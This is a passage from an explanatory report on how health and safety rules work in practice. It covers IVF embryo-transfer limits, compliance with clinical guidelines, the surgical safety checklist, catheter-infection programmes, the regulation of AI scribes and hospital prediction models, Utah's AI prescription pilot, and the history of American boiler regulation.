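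ASRM could reply that a Belgian patient who gave up the second embryo got six subsidised cycles in exchange, while an American patient would have got nothing. Studies of American insurance suggest that cover alone has a modest effect. Some states require insurers to pay for IVF. *Impact of in vitro fertilization state mandates for third party insurance coverage* summarises a 2016 analysis by Provost and colleagues that compared these states with the others. Among women under 35 who received blastocysts, 21.8% had a single embryo transferred in the states with mandates and 13.1% elsewhere. The multiple birth rates were 29.0% and 32.8%. Insured patients still mostly received two embryos, so paying for treatment without a limit like Belgium's left most of the problem in place.

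British data also suggest that funding affects how many embryos are transferred. From 2015 to 2019, all clinics worked under the same regulator and guidance, but 81% of patients aged 37 and under received a single embryo if the National Health Service (NHS) funded their first cycle, compared with 72% if they paid privately. Among patients under 35, the multiple birth rate was 5% for those funded by the NHS and 9% for those who paid privately, and the two groups were equally likely to have a baby. Funding seems to matter less once single transfer is routine. The multiple birth rate almost halved from 2019 to 2024, even though the NHS's share of IVF cycles fell from 35% to 28%.

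## Clinical guidelines and the surgical safety checklist

American fertility doctors took about 25 years to adopt limits that anyone can check by counting embryos. Most clinical guidance is harder to check, and studies in the United States and Australia suggest doctors follow it little more than half the time. Hospitals can also report high compliance with little benefit to patients, as happened in Ontario, Canada, with the surgical safety checklist. Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals that first tried the World Health Organization (WHO) version. Ontario then made its hospitals publish how often they used a checklist. They reported near-perfect compliance, but deaths hardly changed.

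### How often doctors follow guidelines

The best-known estimate comes from McGlynn, Asch and colleagues (2003), in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States*. They telephoned a random sample of adults in 12 metropolitan areas, obtained medical records for 6,712 of them, and compared the records with 439 indicators of good care that expert panels had approved. Patients had received 54.9% of the recommended care. The rate was almost the same for preventive, acute and chronic care but varied widely by condition.

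*CareTrack* (Runciman, Hunt and colleagues, 2012) used similar methods in Australia a decade later. It examined 35,573 encounters between patients and healthcare practitioners and found appropriate care in 57%. Among the 39 practices and hospitals with the most encounters, the rate ranged from 32% to 86%.

The most recent comparable study is *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (2024), which covers people aged 65 and over in 2021. It estimates compliance at 53.2%, with a margin of error that includes both earlier figures. Nursing home residents are a different population, so this is weak evidence about the trend, but it doesn't suggest that compliance has improved.

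| Patients | Period of care | Guidance followed | Lowest condition | Highest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | Late 1990s | 54.9% | Alcohol dependence, 10.5% | Cataract, 78.7% |
| Australian adults | 2009–2010 | 57% | Alcohol dependence, 13% | Coronary artery disease, 90% |
| Australians in long-term care | 2021 | 53.2% | Depression, 12.2% | Bladder and bowel care, 81.3% |

The three averages are similar partly by luck, because the result depends on which patients and recommendations researchers choose. *Disparities in receipt of recommended care among younger versus older medicare beneficiaries* reports that older and disabled Americans on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, received 72.1% of recommended care between 2001 and 2008. *Anaesthesiologists’ guideline adherence in pre-operative evaluation* (2024) reports 47% adherence to 9,743 recommendations about tests before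 surgery.

None of these rates measures how much the guidance changed care, since doctors would have given some of that care anyway. Japan's 2020 guideline on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a better test because researchers could compare practice before and after it was published. *Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis* (2025) tracked 26 recommendations in a national hospital database. Adherence typically changed by less than three percentage points, and differences between hospitals did not shrink. Adherence was high for steps that doctors already took, such as testing blood for bacteria, and low for steps that required them to change.

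### Why doctors depart from guidelines

Some doctors depart from a guideline because they do not know about it or disagree with it, but there are also sound reasons to do so. *Measuring guideline adherence in physiotherapy* lists patients' preferences, other illnesses that the guideline doesn't adequately address, and recommendations that apply only in certain circumstances. Beta-blockers, for example, help many heart patients but can be dangerous for someone who also has asthma. Following every guideline for a patient with five illnesses could mean prescribing drugs that interact badly. Full compliance is therefore not a sensible target, and some physiotherapy researchers count a therapist as adherent at 75% or 80% compliance.

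These exceptions probably explain only part of the gap. Runciman and colleagues told their reviewers to leave out cases in which a treatment was unsuitable, such as beta-blockers for people with asthma. They still found that practitioners had responded appropriately at only 5% of 40 encounters with patients whose blood pressure was dangerously high (at least 180/110). Some care may have gone unrecorded, but the researchers cite an estimate that this exaggerates non-compliance by no more than 10%. The study probably also made compliance look better than it was, because more than half of the practices and hospitals approached refused access to their records, and those that agreed may have been better than average.

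In a letter about the Australian study, Mackay (2012) criticised its indicators on the grounds that many guidelines rest only on expert opinion, so a doctor who follows a different expert opinion counts as giving deficient care. The study's consultation gives this objection some support. Runciman and colleagues sent draft indicators to 319 experts and got 45 replies, none of them from the 69 people approached as general practitioners, although general practices supplied about two-thirds of the study's encounters.

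A compliance rate can fall while more patients receive the recommended treatment. *Nonadherence to changing guidelines in early breast cancer over two decades* compares patients from 1992–1996 with those from 2007–2011. Between those periods, the share of patients for whom guidelines recommended drug treatment in addition to surgery rose from 43.8% to 98.9%. The share of all patients who received it as recommended doubled, from 33.2% to 68.9%, yet adherence fell from 82.2% to 70.1%. In the earlier period, doctors had complied in about half of all cases by not giving the drugs.

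### The eight-hospital trial of the checklist

WHO published guidelines for safe surgery in 2008, and researchers condensed them into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour, and count the sponges and needles.

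Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. At each hospital, a full-time data collector with no clinical duties recorded what happened to patients in one to four operating rooms. The researchers then told the local investigator which safety steps staff were missing and helped to introduce the checklist with lectures, a video and a visit. They compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

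Governments and hospitals adopted the checklist quickly. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* describes an alert from Britain's National Patient Safety Agency that required every hospital in England and Wales to use it by February 2010. In Colorado, the main medical liability insurer helped the state's hospital association and medical society adapt it.

Only 56.7% of patients in the trial received all six of the measured safety steps after the checklist was introduced, up from 34.2% before. Better compliance also does not fully explain the results at individual hospitals. At one, staff performed all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after, but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient received all six steps in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The second result is easier to explain, because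 correct use of antibiotics there rose from about 30% to 96% of patients and wound infections dropped sharply. At the first hospital, the improvement must have come from something the researchers did not measure, such as better teamwork, or from something other than the checklist, including chance.

### Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in three-month periods before and after each one introduced its checklist.

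| | Eight-hospital trial | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Compliance | 56.7% of patients received all six measured steps | Hospitals reported 92% at first, then 98% or more |

The fall in deaths was not statistically significant. If it was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify using a checklist. But the results were compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they rule out an effect as large as the one in the trial.

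Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, since about 60% had day surgery, but this does not explain the difference. Among patients who stayed in hospital, deaths fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not statistically significant either.

Box-ticking is a more plausible explanation. Each Ontario hospital judged its own compliance, typically through a nurse who noted whether the team had completed the checklist, and the ministry published the result. Hospitals had an incentive to report high figures and little to fear from doing so. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes an editorial, published with the study, in which Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient safety researcher, doubted the reported compliance. At a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory, staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Patients there with a complete checklist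 were much less likely to die than patients before its introduction, while the others did no better. Urbach and colleagues warn that much of this difference probably comes from selection. Staff may well skip the checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die.

Others blamed the short follow-up, arguing that a large health system needs more than a few months to change how surgical teams work. However, the eight-hospital trial began collecting its results in the first week of use. Urbach and colleagues also got similar results with longer and shorter periods, and found no greater benefit at hospitals that had adopted the checklist early. A stronger objection is that Ontario required no formal team training. Apart from the eight-hospital trial, the studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of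 checklists. Almost all Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but that could mean much less than the visits and feedback in the trial.

The first result may also have overstated the checklist's effect. Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison can't separate that effect from other improvements made at the same time. Staff may also work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues replied that the study took less than a year, too short for such a large improvement to happen by itself, and that results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room. The second point is only partly reassuring, because staff knew about the study even when nobody was watching. Ontario's study was also a before-and-after comparison, but surgery tends to get safer over time, so that design should have made the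 checklist look more effective than it was.

Scotland's experience suggests that a national programme can do better than Ontario's. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2024) summarises a study of hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014, which linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in deaths after surgery. Deaths fell fastest while hospitals were introducing it, and patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement. But the checklist was one part of a wider safety programme, so the whole fall can't be attributed to it.

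Ontario's results most likely arose because the trial overstated the benefit and many hospitals adopted the form without changing how their teams worked. The compliance figures cannot show how much each factor contributed. The public can learn from a figure of 98% that someone recorded a checklist as done, but not whether the surgeon stopped to listen.

### Catheter infections in Michigan

Another medical checklist had an even more striking early success. Patients in intensive care often need a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein and can let bacteria into the blood. More than 100 intensive care units in Michigan joined the Keystone programme, which promoted five precautions: washing hands, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, covering the patient with sterile drapes, choosing a safer vein and removing lines as soon as possible. Infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4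 per 1,000 days that patients had a line in place.

Press accounts often credited the checklist, but the programme also included regular meetings, training in safety culture and constant feedback on infection rates. Dixon-Woods (2011), a study of why the programme worked, described the infection data as "a disciplinary force" and said the programme had "hard edges", as its leaders sometimes threatened lagging units with sanctions. The Michigan programme had no control group, but a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using it improved faster than others, so the effect was probably real.

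### The English copy

England's version, Matching Michigan, ran from April 2009 to March 2011 under the National Patient Safety Agency and covered more than 200 intensive care units. The average infection rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 line-days, almost the same as Michigan's final figure, so the programme had worked by the standard of evidence used in Michigan.

But English units joined in four groups, one after another, so researchers could compare those in the programme with those still waiting. If the programme was responsible, infections should have fallen faster in the units that had joined. Instead, each new group started at about the rate the previous one had already reached. Infections that patients had caught before they arrived in intensive care, which the programme did not target, fell just as quickly. Any effect beyond the existing trend was too small to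 detect, although the waiting units were imperfect controls because they had heard about the programme and may have started early.

The trend had several possible causes. The health department had promoted the same precautions since 2007, law or regulation required hospitals to report some bloodstream infections, and a 2006 Act had given inspectors new powers over infection control. England is therefore a poor test of guidance on its own, since statutory pressure may have produced some of the improvement before the programme began.

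### What observers saw on the wards

For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme. One of the researchers had been the programme's senior clinical adviser. Staff in one unit said that the programme had transformed their practice, and staff in five others said it had strengthened what they were already doing. It made little difference in the other 11 programme units.

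The units that changed had senior doctors and nurses who believed in the programme and worked together. In the transformed unit, staff had assumed they had no serious problem until their own data showed a high infection rate. A consultant (a senior doctor) then had nurses watch every insertion and interrupt if they saw a mistake, even when a consultant was inserting the line. Elsewhere, a junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because the consultant on duty did it that way. One senior nurse said that where hospital executives only sent emails demanding the figures, staff went "back to just tick boxing".

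Staff also cared who was behind the programme. In Michigan it had come from a prestigious university and the state's hospital association. In England it came from a government agency, and one consultant, who would have preferred the same measures to come from a professional society, complained that it was "dumped on top of us from above". However, some local leaders found the government's backing useful because it helped them get resources and persuade reluctant colleagues that they now had to comply.

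Checklist use was a poor guide to what staff were doing. Only eight of the 17 units understood that they should use the checklist during the insertion instead of filling it in afterwards as an audit, and only two consistently used it that way. Yet hygiene was mostly very good, including in the two units outside the programme. English staff had largely adopted the precautions without the checklist. In Ontario, hospitals recorded completing checklists, but there was little sign of better results.

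### Problems with counting infections

Infection rates should be harder to fake than a ticked box because they measure outcomes, but they also depend on how hospitals collect the data. Dixon-Woods (2013) points out in *What counts?* that infection rates now carry financial and reputational penalties, and that some people suspect hospitals of manipulating them. The study's observers found large differences in how English units applied the definitions and when they sent blood samples for testing. According to Running Hospital's *Artless rather than artful variability* (2013), the study contradicts the common suspicion that staff skew the figures on purpose.

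Differences in how often units test can make a ranking worthless even when every unit reports honestly. In a separate check of 17 units, the number of blood tests ranged from about 5 to 40 for every 100 days of patient care. Outside reviewers agreed with the units' classification of 94% of the positive tests, but a unit that rarely tests will miss infections however carefully it classifies its positive results. Michigan's programme had asked for figures from infection control staff who were independent of the intensive care units, while England let each unit choose its own method.

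The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013), which draws on the same research, advises policymakers to be cautious about attaching rewards or penalties to such figures. The English units now have a common system for counting infections, which *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025) traces to a group set up in 2011 in response to uneven reporting in Matching Michigan.

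## AI tools in hospitals and general practice

Doctors now use AI to write up consultations, and hospitals use it to predict which patients will deteriorate. Medical device law covers only some of this software, and guidance governs much of the rest. British GPs (family doctors) often started using AI note-taking software because a colleague recommended it, and few say they stopped because the health service told them to. Many US hospitals have not checked whether their prediction software works on their own patients, though richer hospitals are more likely to have done so.

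### Where medical device law stops

Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software intended for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), looks for the intended purpose in the manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, explains how this applies to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up.

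A scribe is not a device if it only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to check. It becomes one if it suggests diagnoses or orders tests by itself. Advertising alone can also make a scribe a device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe does exactly what an exempt product does but counts as a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer does not exempt a product that offers diagnoses. However, an exempt scribe does not become a device if a doctor misuses it to get a diagnosis.

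Software that a hospital builds for its own patients usually falls outside the British regulations too, because the hospital never puts it on the market.

American law defines medical devices differently. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support software from the definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To be excluded, software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and give its recommendations to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

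Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said that the FDA's 2022 guidance on these criteria added conditions that Congress had not written, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes is unusual for changes of this size. Lawyers disagree about how big the changes are. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls them incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) emphasises that more products can now go on sale without FDA review.

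The American exemption depends on what a doctor could check, and a busy doctor may check less. Both agencies also used guidance to decide how far a statute reaches. A company that disagrees can go to court, but a patient is unlikely to know that an agency has changed its interpretation.

### How British doctors took up AI scribes

AI scribes appeal to overworked doctors. The GMC's *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients* (2026) reports that 60% of GPs find it difficult at least once a week to provide the care they would like, and that paperwork is a common reason.

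NHS England, which runs the country's health service, published its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* in April 2025 and later revised it. NHS England asks organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, assess the risks to patients and their data, train staff, and make sure that users approve each output before anyone acts on it. In June 2025 its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, told organisations not to use non-compliant products, warning that they were "still being widely used in clinical practice", according to Healthcare Management's *Doctors 'using unapproved AI software' to record appointments, investigation reveals*. Patient Safety Learning's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects* (2025) quotes a warning in his letter that the local hospital trust, practice or individual clinician would be liable.

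Two surveys soon afterwards gave very different estimates of how many GPs used scribes. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed members of a doctors' website, while *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed GPs recruited through a market research company that paid them £20 each. A larger survey by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, asked about AI of any kind, and Clinical Services Journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* reports the results.

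| Survey | GPs | When | Share using |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blease and colleagues | 1,003 | August 2025 | 14% (scribes) |
| Derksen and colleagues | 598 | September to October 2025 | 40% (scribes) |
| Nuffield Trust and Royal College | About 2,100 | Published December 2025 | 28% (any AI) |

The 40% estimate is probably too high, since only 28% of GPs in the largest survey used any AI. In RCGP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 57% of the AI users who specified a purpose mentioned documentation. That is about 16% of all GPs (57% of 28%), close to the lower estimate.

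The June letter seems to have had little direct effect. Derksen and colleagues found 240 current users and 136 who had stopped. Only 12 of the 136 gave an official request as a reason. Another 38 cited legal risk, which the letter had stressed, so it may have worked partly by making people afraid of liability. The comparison between current and former users is imperfect, because some current users may have had compliant products and some former users had stopped before the letter.

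NHS England had written its guidance mainly for people who choose technology for organisations, and said it was not meant for individuals using tools without their organisation's supervision. But 63% of current scribe users had picked their tool on a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% said their practice had commissioned it. In the Nuffield survey, 15% of GPs, more than half of those using AI, used tools they had found themselves, some of them alongside tools from their practice. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* found that some practices and local health boards forbade all AI while others encouraged it.

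NHS England then tried to make compliant products easier to find. In October 2025 it invited suppliers to join a register, which it published in January 2026, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Latest news*. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England does only "preliminary completion checks" and endorses none of them. The register saves a practice some research, but a listing does not mean anyone independent has tested the product.

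### Errors and consent

The main safeguard is the clinician who reads the note before saving it. Among the 141 scribe users that Blease and colleagues surveyed, 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% rated the errors they saw as significant or critical. About 16% corrected no more than a tenth of their notes, but the survey doesn't show whether those GPs had accurate software or weren't reading closely. Users reported most trouble with the notes that also take longest to check, which come from consultations where several people were in the room, the patient's history was complicated or the patient's first language was not English.

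Some errors reach patients. In a case from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage. The scribe left out "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that patients are often the ones who notice such mistakes.

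Of the current users who told Derksen and colleagues how they used scribes, about 9% also relied on them for clinical decisions, for example to suggest possible diagnoses. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence*, a survey of 1,005 GPs, found that 95% of those who used generative AI tools said they had received no professional training in them.

Official policy on consent is looser than most patients want. In April 2026, NHS England issued guidance, written with input from the data protection regulator, that requires openness about the use of scribes but not explicit consent for using them in a patient's own care (Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*, 2026). A Healthwatch England poll found that 81% of people want health professionals to ask first (Healthcare Management's *Eight in ten people want right to give consent*).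 In August 2025, 63% of scribe users in the survey by Blease and colleagues routinely asked. One who didn't said that using a scribe was no different from dictating a letter. Asking seems to cause few problems, because 89% of the GPs who asked said that no more than a tenth of patients refused. NHS England could probably have required doctors to ask without putting many of them off using scribes.

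### The July ruling on scribes

In July 2026, the MHRA issued a ruling that reversed part of NHS England's advice. NHS England had said that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise would probably count as a medical device, and in its June 2025 letter it demanded that any product that summarised be registered in Class I, the lowest risk class. SSLMCs, which represents local GPs, had passed this advice on to its members. On the MHRA's reading, the law had never required GPs to reject an unregistered scribe on these grounds, as some may have done.

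The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that these products are "inference machines" because they decide what is important enough to include in a summary. It also points out that similar products can fall under different rules because of how they are marketed, and that doctors and hospitals will bear more of the blame for errors. The college is right that leaving something out of a summary can harm a patient as much as a wrong suggestion can. But the MHRA was applying regulations that define a device by its purpose, so the better remedy is to change the definition.

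Losing Class I registration matters less than it may seem, because manufacturers declare it themselves without independent certification. But registration also obliged them to monitor the product after sale, and without that duty hospitals and practices depend more on their contracts. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, tells boards to secure the right to audit suppliers and to manage changes when a supplier updates its AI model. A large hospital trust has lawyers who can negotiate such terms, but a small general practice will more often have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

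### Prediction models in American hospitals

American hospitals use prediction models mainly to identify patients at risk. In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. They found that 65% of hospitals used such models, and that 79% of those hospitals had models from the company that supplied their electronic health records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*. Of the hospitals using models, 92% predicted risks for inpatients and 79% identified high-risk outpatients, MedTech Dive reported.

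Only 61% of the hospitals using models had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had checked for bias. About 25% of all surveyed hospitals used models without a local accuracy check, and about 36% used them without a local bias check.

Local checks matter because a model learns from particular patients and may do worse on others. Hospitals were more likely to check their models if they had built them themselves, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

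*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a government report from ASTP/ONC, found that 71% of hospitals were using predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Adoption was still lower at small, rural, independent and government-owned hospitals. It also reported that most hospitals using these models evaluated them for accuracy and bias. That appears to be an improvement on the 44% a year earlier, but the two analyses may define evaluation differently. The fastest-growing uses were billing and scheduling, where a poor model is less likely to injure anyone.

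### Local judgement and poorer hospitals

There is a good argument for leaving these decisions to hospitals. Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* describes Stanford researcher Nigam Shah's view that companies want to train a model once and sell it many times, even though it may fail somewhere new. Shah would rather hospitals shared methods so that each could train and evaluate models on its own patients. National approval could not replace this local evaluation, because a model that works in Boston may not work in rural Montana.

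The argument depends on hospitals being able to do the work. Nong told the University of Minnesota that many better-funded hospitals can design and test models for their own patients, while those with fewer resources buy theirs "off the shelf". These hospitals therefore have the most reason to check their models but are often the least able to do so.

Even with more money, a small hospital may have too few patients to test its model reliably. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 people a year and 20 of them deteriorate in the way its model is meant to predict. If the model flags 16 of the 20, it has caught 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If a tenth of the patients belong to an ethnic minority, a check for bias in catching these cases would rest on about two people from that group.

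Many hospitals buy models from their records supplier, so those with the same model could pool their results. Someone would have to organise this, and suppliers have little reason to volunteer for a comparison that might embarrass them.

British evidence on inequality is mixed. The Nuffield survey found that practices in deprived areas were less likely to provide AI tools, and Blease and colleagues found fewer scribe users in the smallest practices. But Derksen and colleagues found almost no link between use and the characteristics of the local population.

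### What professional bodies can enforce

Medical regulators mostly apply their existing rules to AI. The General Medical Council's standards cover a doctor's record-keeping and decisions whether or not the doctor used software. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for what they do with AI. This gives doctors a reason to check an AI scribe's notes, but a medical council has no power over the company that made the scribe. It also can't easily discipline anyone for buying an untested prediction model, because hospital managers often make that choice.

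The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, told GPs in 2025 to use AI scribes only if the maker had registered them as medical devices and someone had assessed their safety and data protection. The MHRA's ruling undermined the first condition within about a year.

The American body with the most influence over hospitals is the Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits them. Hospitals can use its accreditation to show that they meet the conditions for payment by Medicare. In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI, a non-profit group, to bring guidance on AI to more than 80% of American healthcare organisations. Their first guidance, published that September, covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety incidents, among other things (Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint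 Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*).

A certification programme followed in June 2026, and Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) describes it as voluntary. A hospital that ignores it keeps its accreditation and its Medicare payments. The certificate covers only how an organisation governs its AI. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, the programme does not evaluate individual products, so a hospital with excellent AI governance could still be using an inaccurate model.

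The National Law Review expects the guidance to influence future accreditation. That would give hospitals a financial reason to follow it, which Britain's guidance on scribes does not. But inspectors would have to ask for test results as well as policies, or hospitals might comply only on paper, as Ontario's did with the surgical checklist. Poorer hospitals would also need help, or the rule would mainly penalise those that cannot afford to comply.

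### Utah's staged approval

Utah chose a stricter arrangement for a riskier use of AI. Software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, as part of a state programme that lets companies test new products under supervision. The state describes it as the first AI to prescribe routine refills legally (Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*).

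In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, doctors check the software's decisions for the first 250 patients as they happen and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a different rule, in which doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. Checking each class separately would be safer, because software that handles blood pressure pills well may still make mistakes with antidepressants.

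If doctors in such a review find no serious errors, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible error rate at three divided by the number of cases they checked. That is 1.2% for 250 patients and 0.24% for 1,250. At 0.24%, 100,000 renewals could include 240 serious errors, so the later samples matter too.

Utah can impose these conditions because the software has no right to prescribe without the state's permission. A company selling a scribe in England needs no such permission if its product only takes notes. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts had not worked out whether the company whose software prescribes in Utah would be liable for mistakes as a doctor would be.

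Britain may adopt a similar approach for AI that counts as a medical device. In September 2026 a commission set up by the MHRA recommended approving new AI models in stages, with close supervision at first (the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). It also recommended continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers, and the government has promised to respond. The public would probably welcome these measures. In a poll in May, 76% of people wanted official approval for AI tools used in patient care even if it slowed their adoption, and 17% thought doctors should choose freely (King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare*).

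HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes the commission's plan, under which early versions of AI software would go to hospitals that can show they are ready to use AI safely. That is sensible for the first patients, but most of the early evidence would then come from well-prepared hospitals, and the MHRA would still need to find out whether the same software works in the others.

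## Boiler codes written by engineers and adopted by states

After boiler explosions had killed thousands of people, American engineers wrote rules for steam boilers, and state laws, inspectors and insurers made manufacturers and owners follow them. An inspector who does not work for the manufacturer examines each new boiler before it is used, whereas an English supplier of AI note-taking software mostly vouches for its own product. The system has two weaknesses. The engineers who write the code often work for companies that it affects, and their society sells the text of rules that most states have made law.

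### Explosions on boats and in factories

A boiler holds water under pressure at a temperature well above its normal boiling point. If the metal ruptures, some of the water turns to steam at once, with enough force to demolish a building.

Boiler explosions first drew attention on steamboats. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that about 3,270 people died in American steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848. Boilers also exploded in factories and mills. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company counted 170 boiler explosions across the country in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Woodworking mills had 47 of the explosions, more than any other industry.

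The explosion that did most to change the rules killed 58 people on 20 March 1905 at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, which employed more than 400. The New England Historical Society explains that the operators had shut down their two-year-old boiler for maintenance and gone back to an older one. The older boiler exploded at 7.50 in the morning. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) describes how the roof and all four floors collapsed and the wreckage caught fire with workers trapped under timbers and machinery.

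### What the steamboat laws achieved

Congress had passed its first Act regulating steamboat boilers in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati. The Act required federal judges to appoint skilled inspectors with no stake in making engines or boilers, but did not specify what the inspectors should check. Their only pay for the job was a $5 fee from the boat owner for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler without testing it. The Act also made an explosion evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

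The second Act, in 1852, created a federal inspection service at the government's expense. Every year inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, so a boiler that ran at 100 pounds per square inch had to hold 150. Cold water barely expands when metal fails, so a weak boiler would leak instead of exploding. Inspectors could also order changes and license engineers and pilots. The U.S. Congress barred officials from issuing papers to any passenger steamboat that did not comply.

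The table gives the average of the yearly rates on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries, calculated from the figures that Langlois and colleagues published.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | 9.3 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2.3 | 28 |

Boiler explosions had been getting rarer since the 1820s, as craftsmen improved the boilers. Langlois and colleagues found no sign that the 1838 Act changed that trend, but the 1852 Act did, and from 1853 to 1860 the explosion rate was only about 37% of what would be expected from the earlier trend. A simple before-and-after comparison ignores the trend and shows explosions falling by 73% after the 1838 Act and 75% after the 1852 Act.

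The gap narrowed quickly, with the actual rate going from 23% of the predicted rate in 1853 to 58% in 1860, so the Act may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway. Some of the drop may also be due to pumps that kept water flowing to the boiler at the dock, where most explosions happened, since boats began to fit them just before the Act passed. However, when the researchers reran their analysis as if the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, they found no significant effect, which makes the Act a better explanation than a change a few years earlier.

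Langlois and colleagues argue against the historian John Burke, who treated the explosions as a failure of unregulated industry. They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. In the 1830s the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to blow up test boilers in a quarry. The experiments disproved a popular theory that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it until the government circulated long extracts in 1849. The suggestion that research did more than rules is plausible, but their statistics do not test it, though they do show an effect of the 1852 Act.

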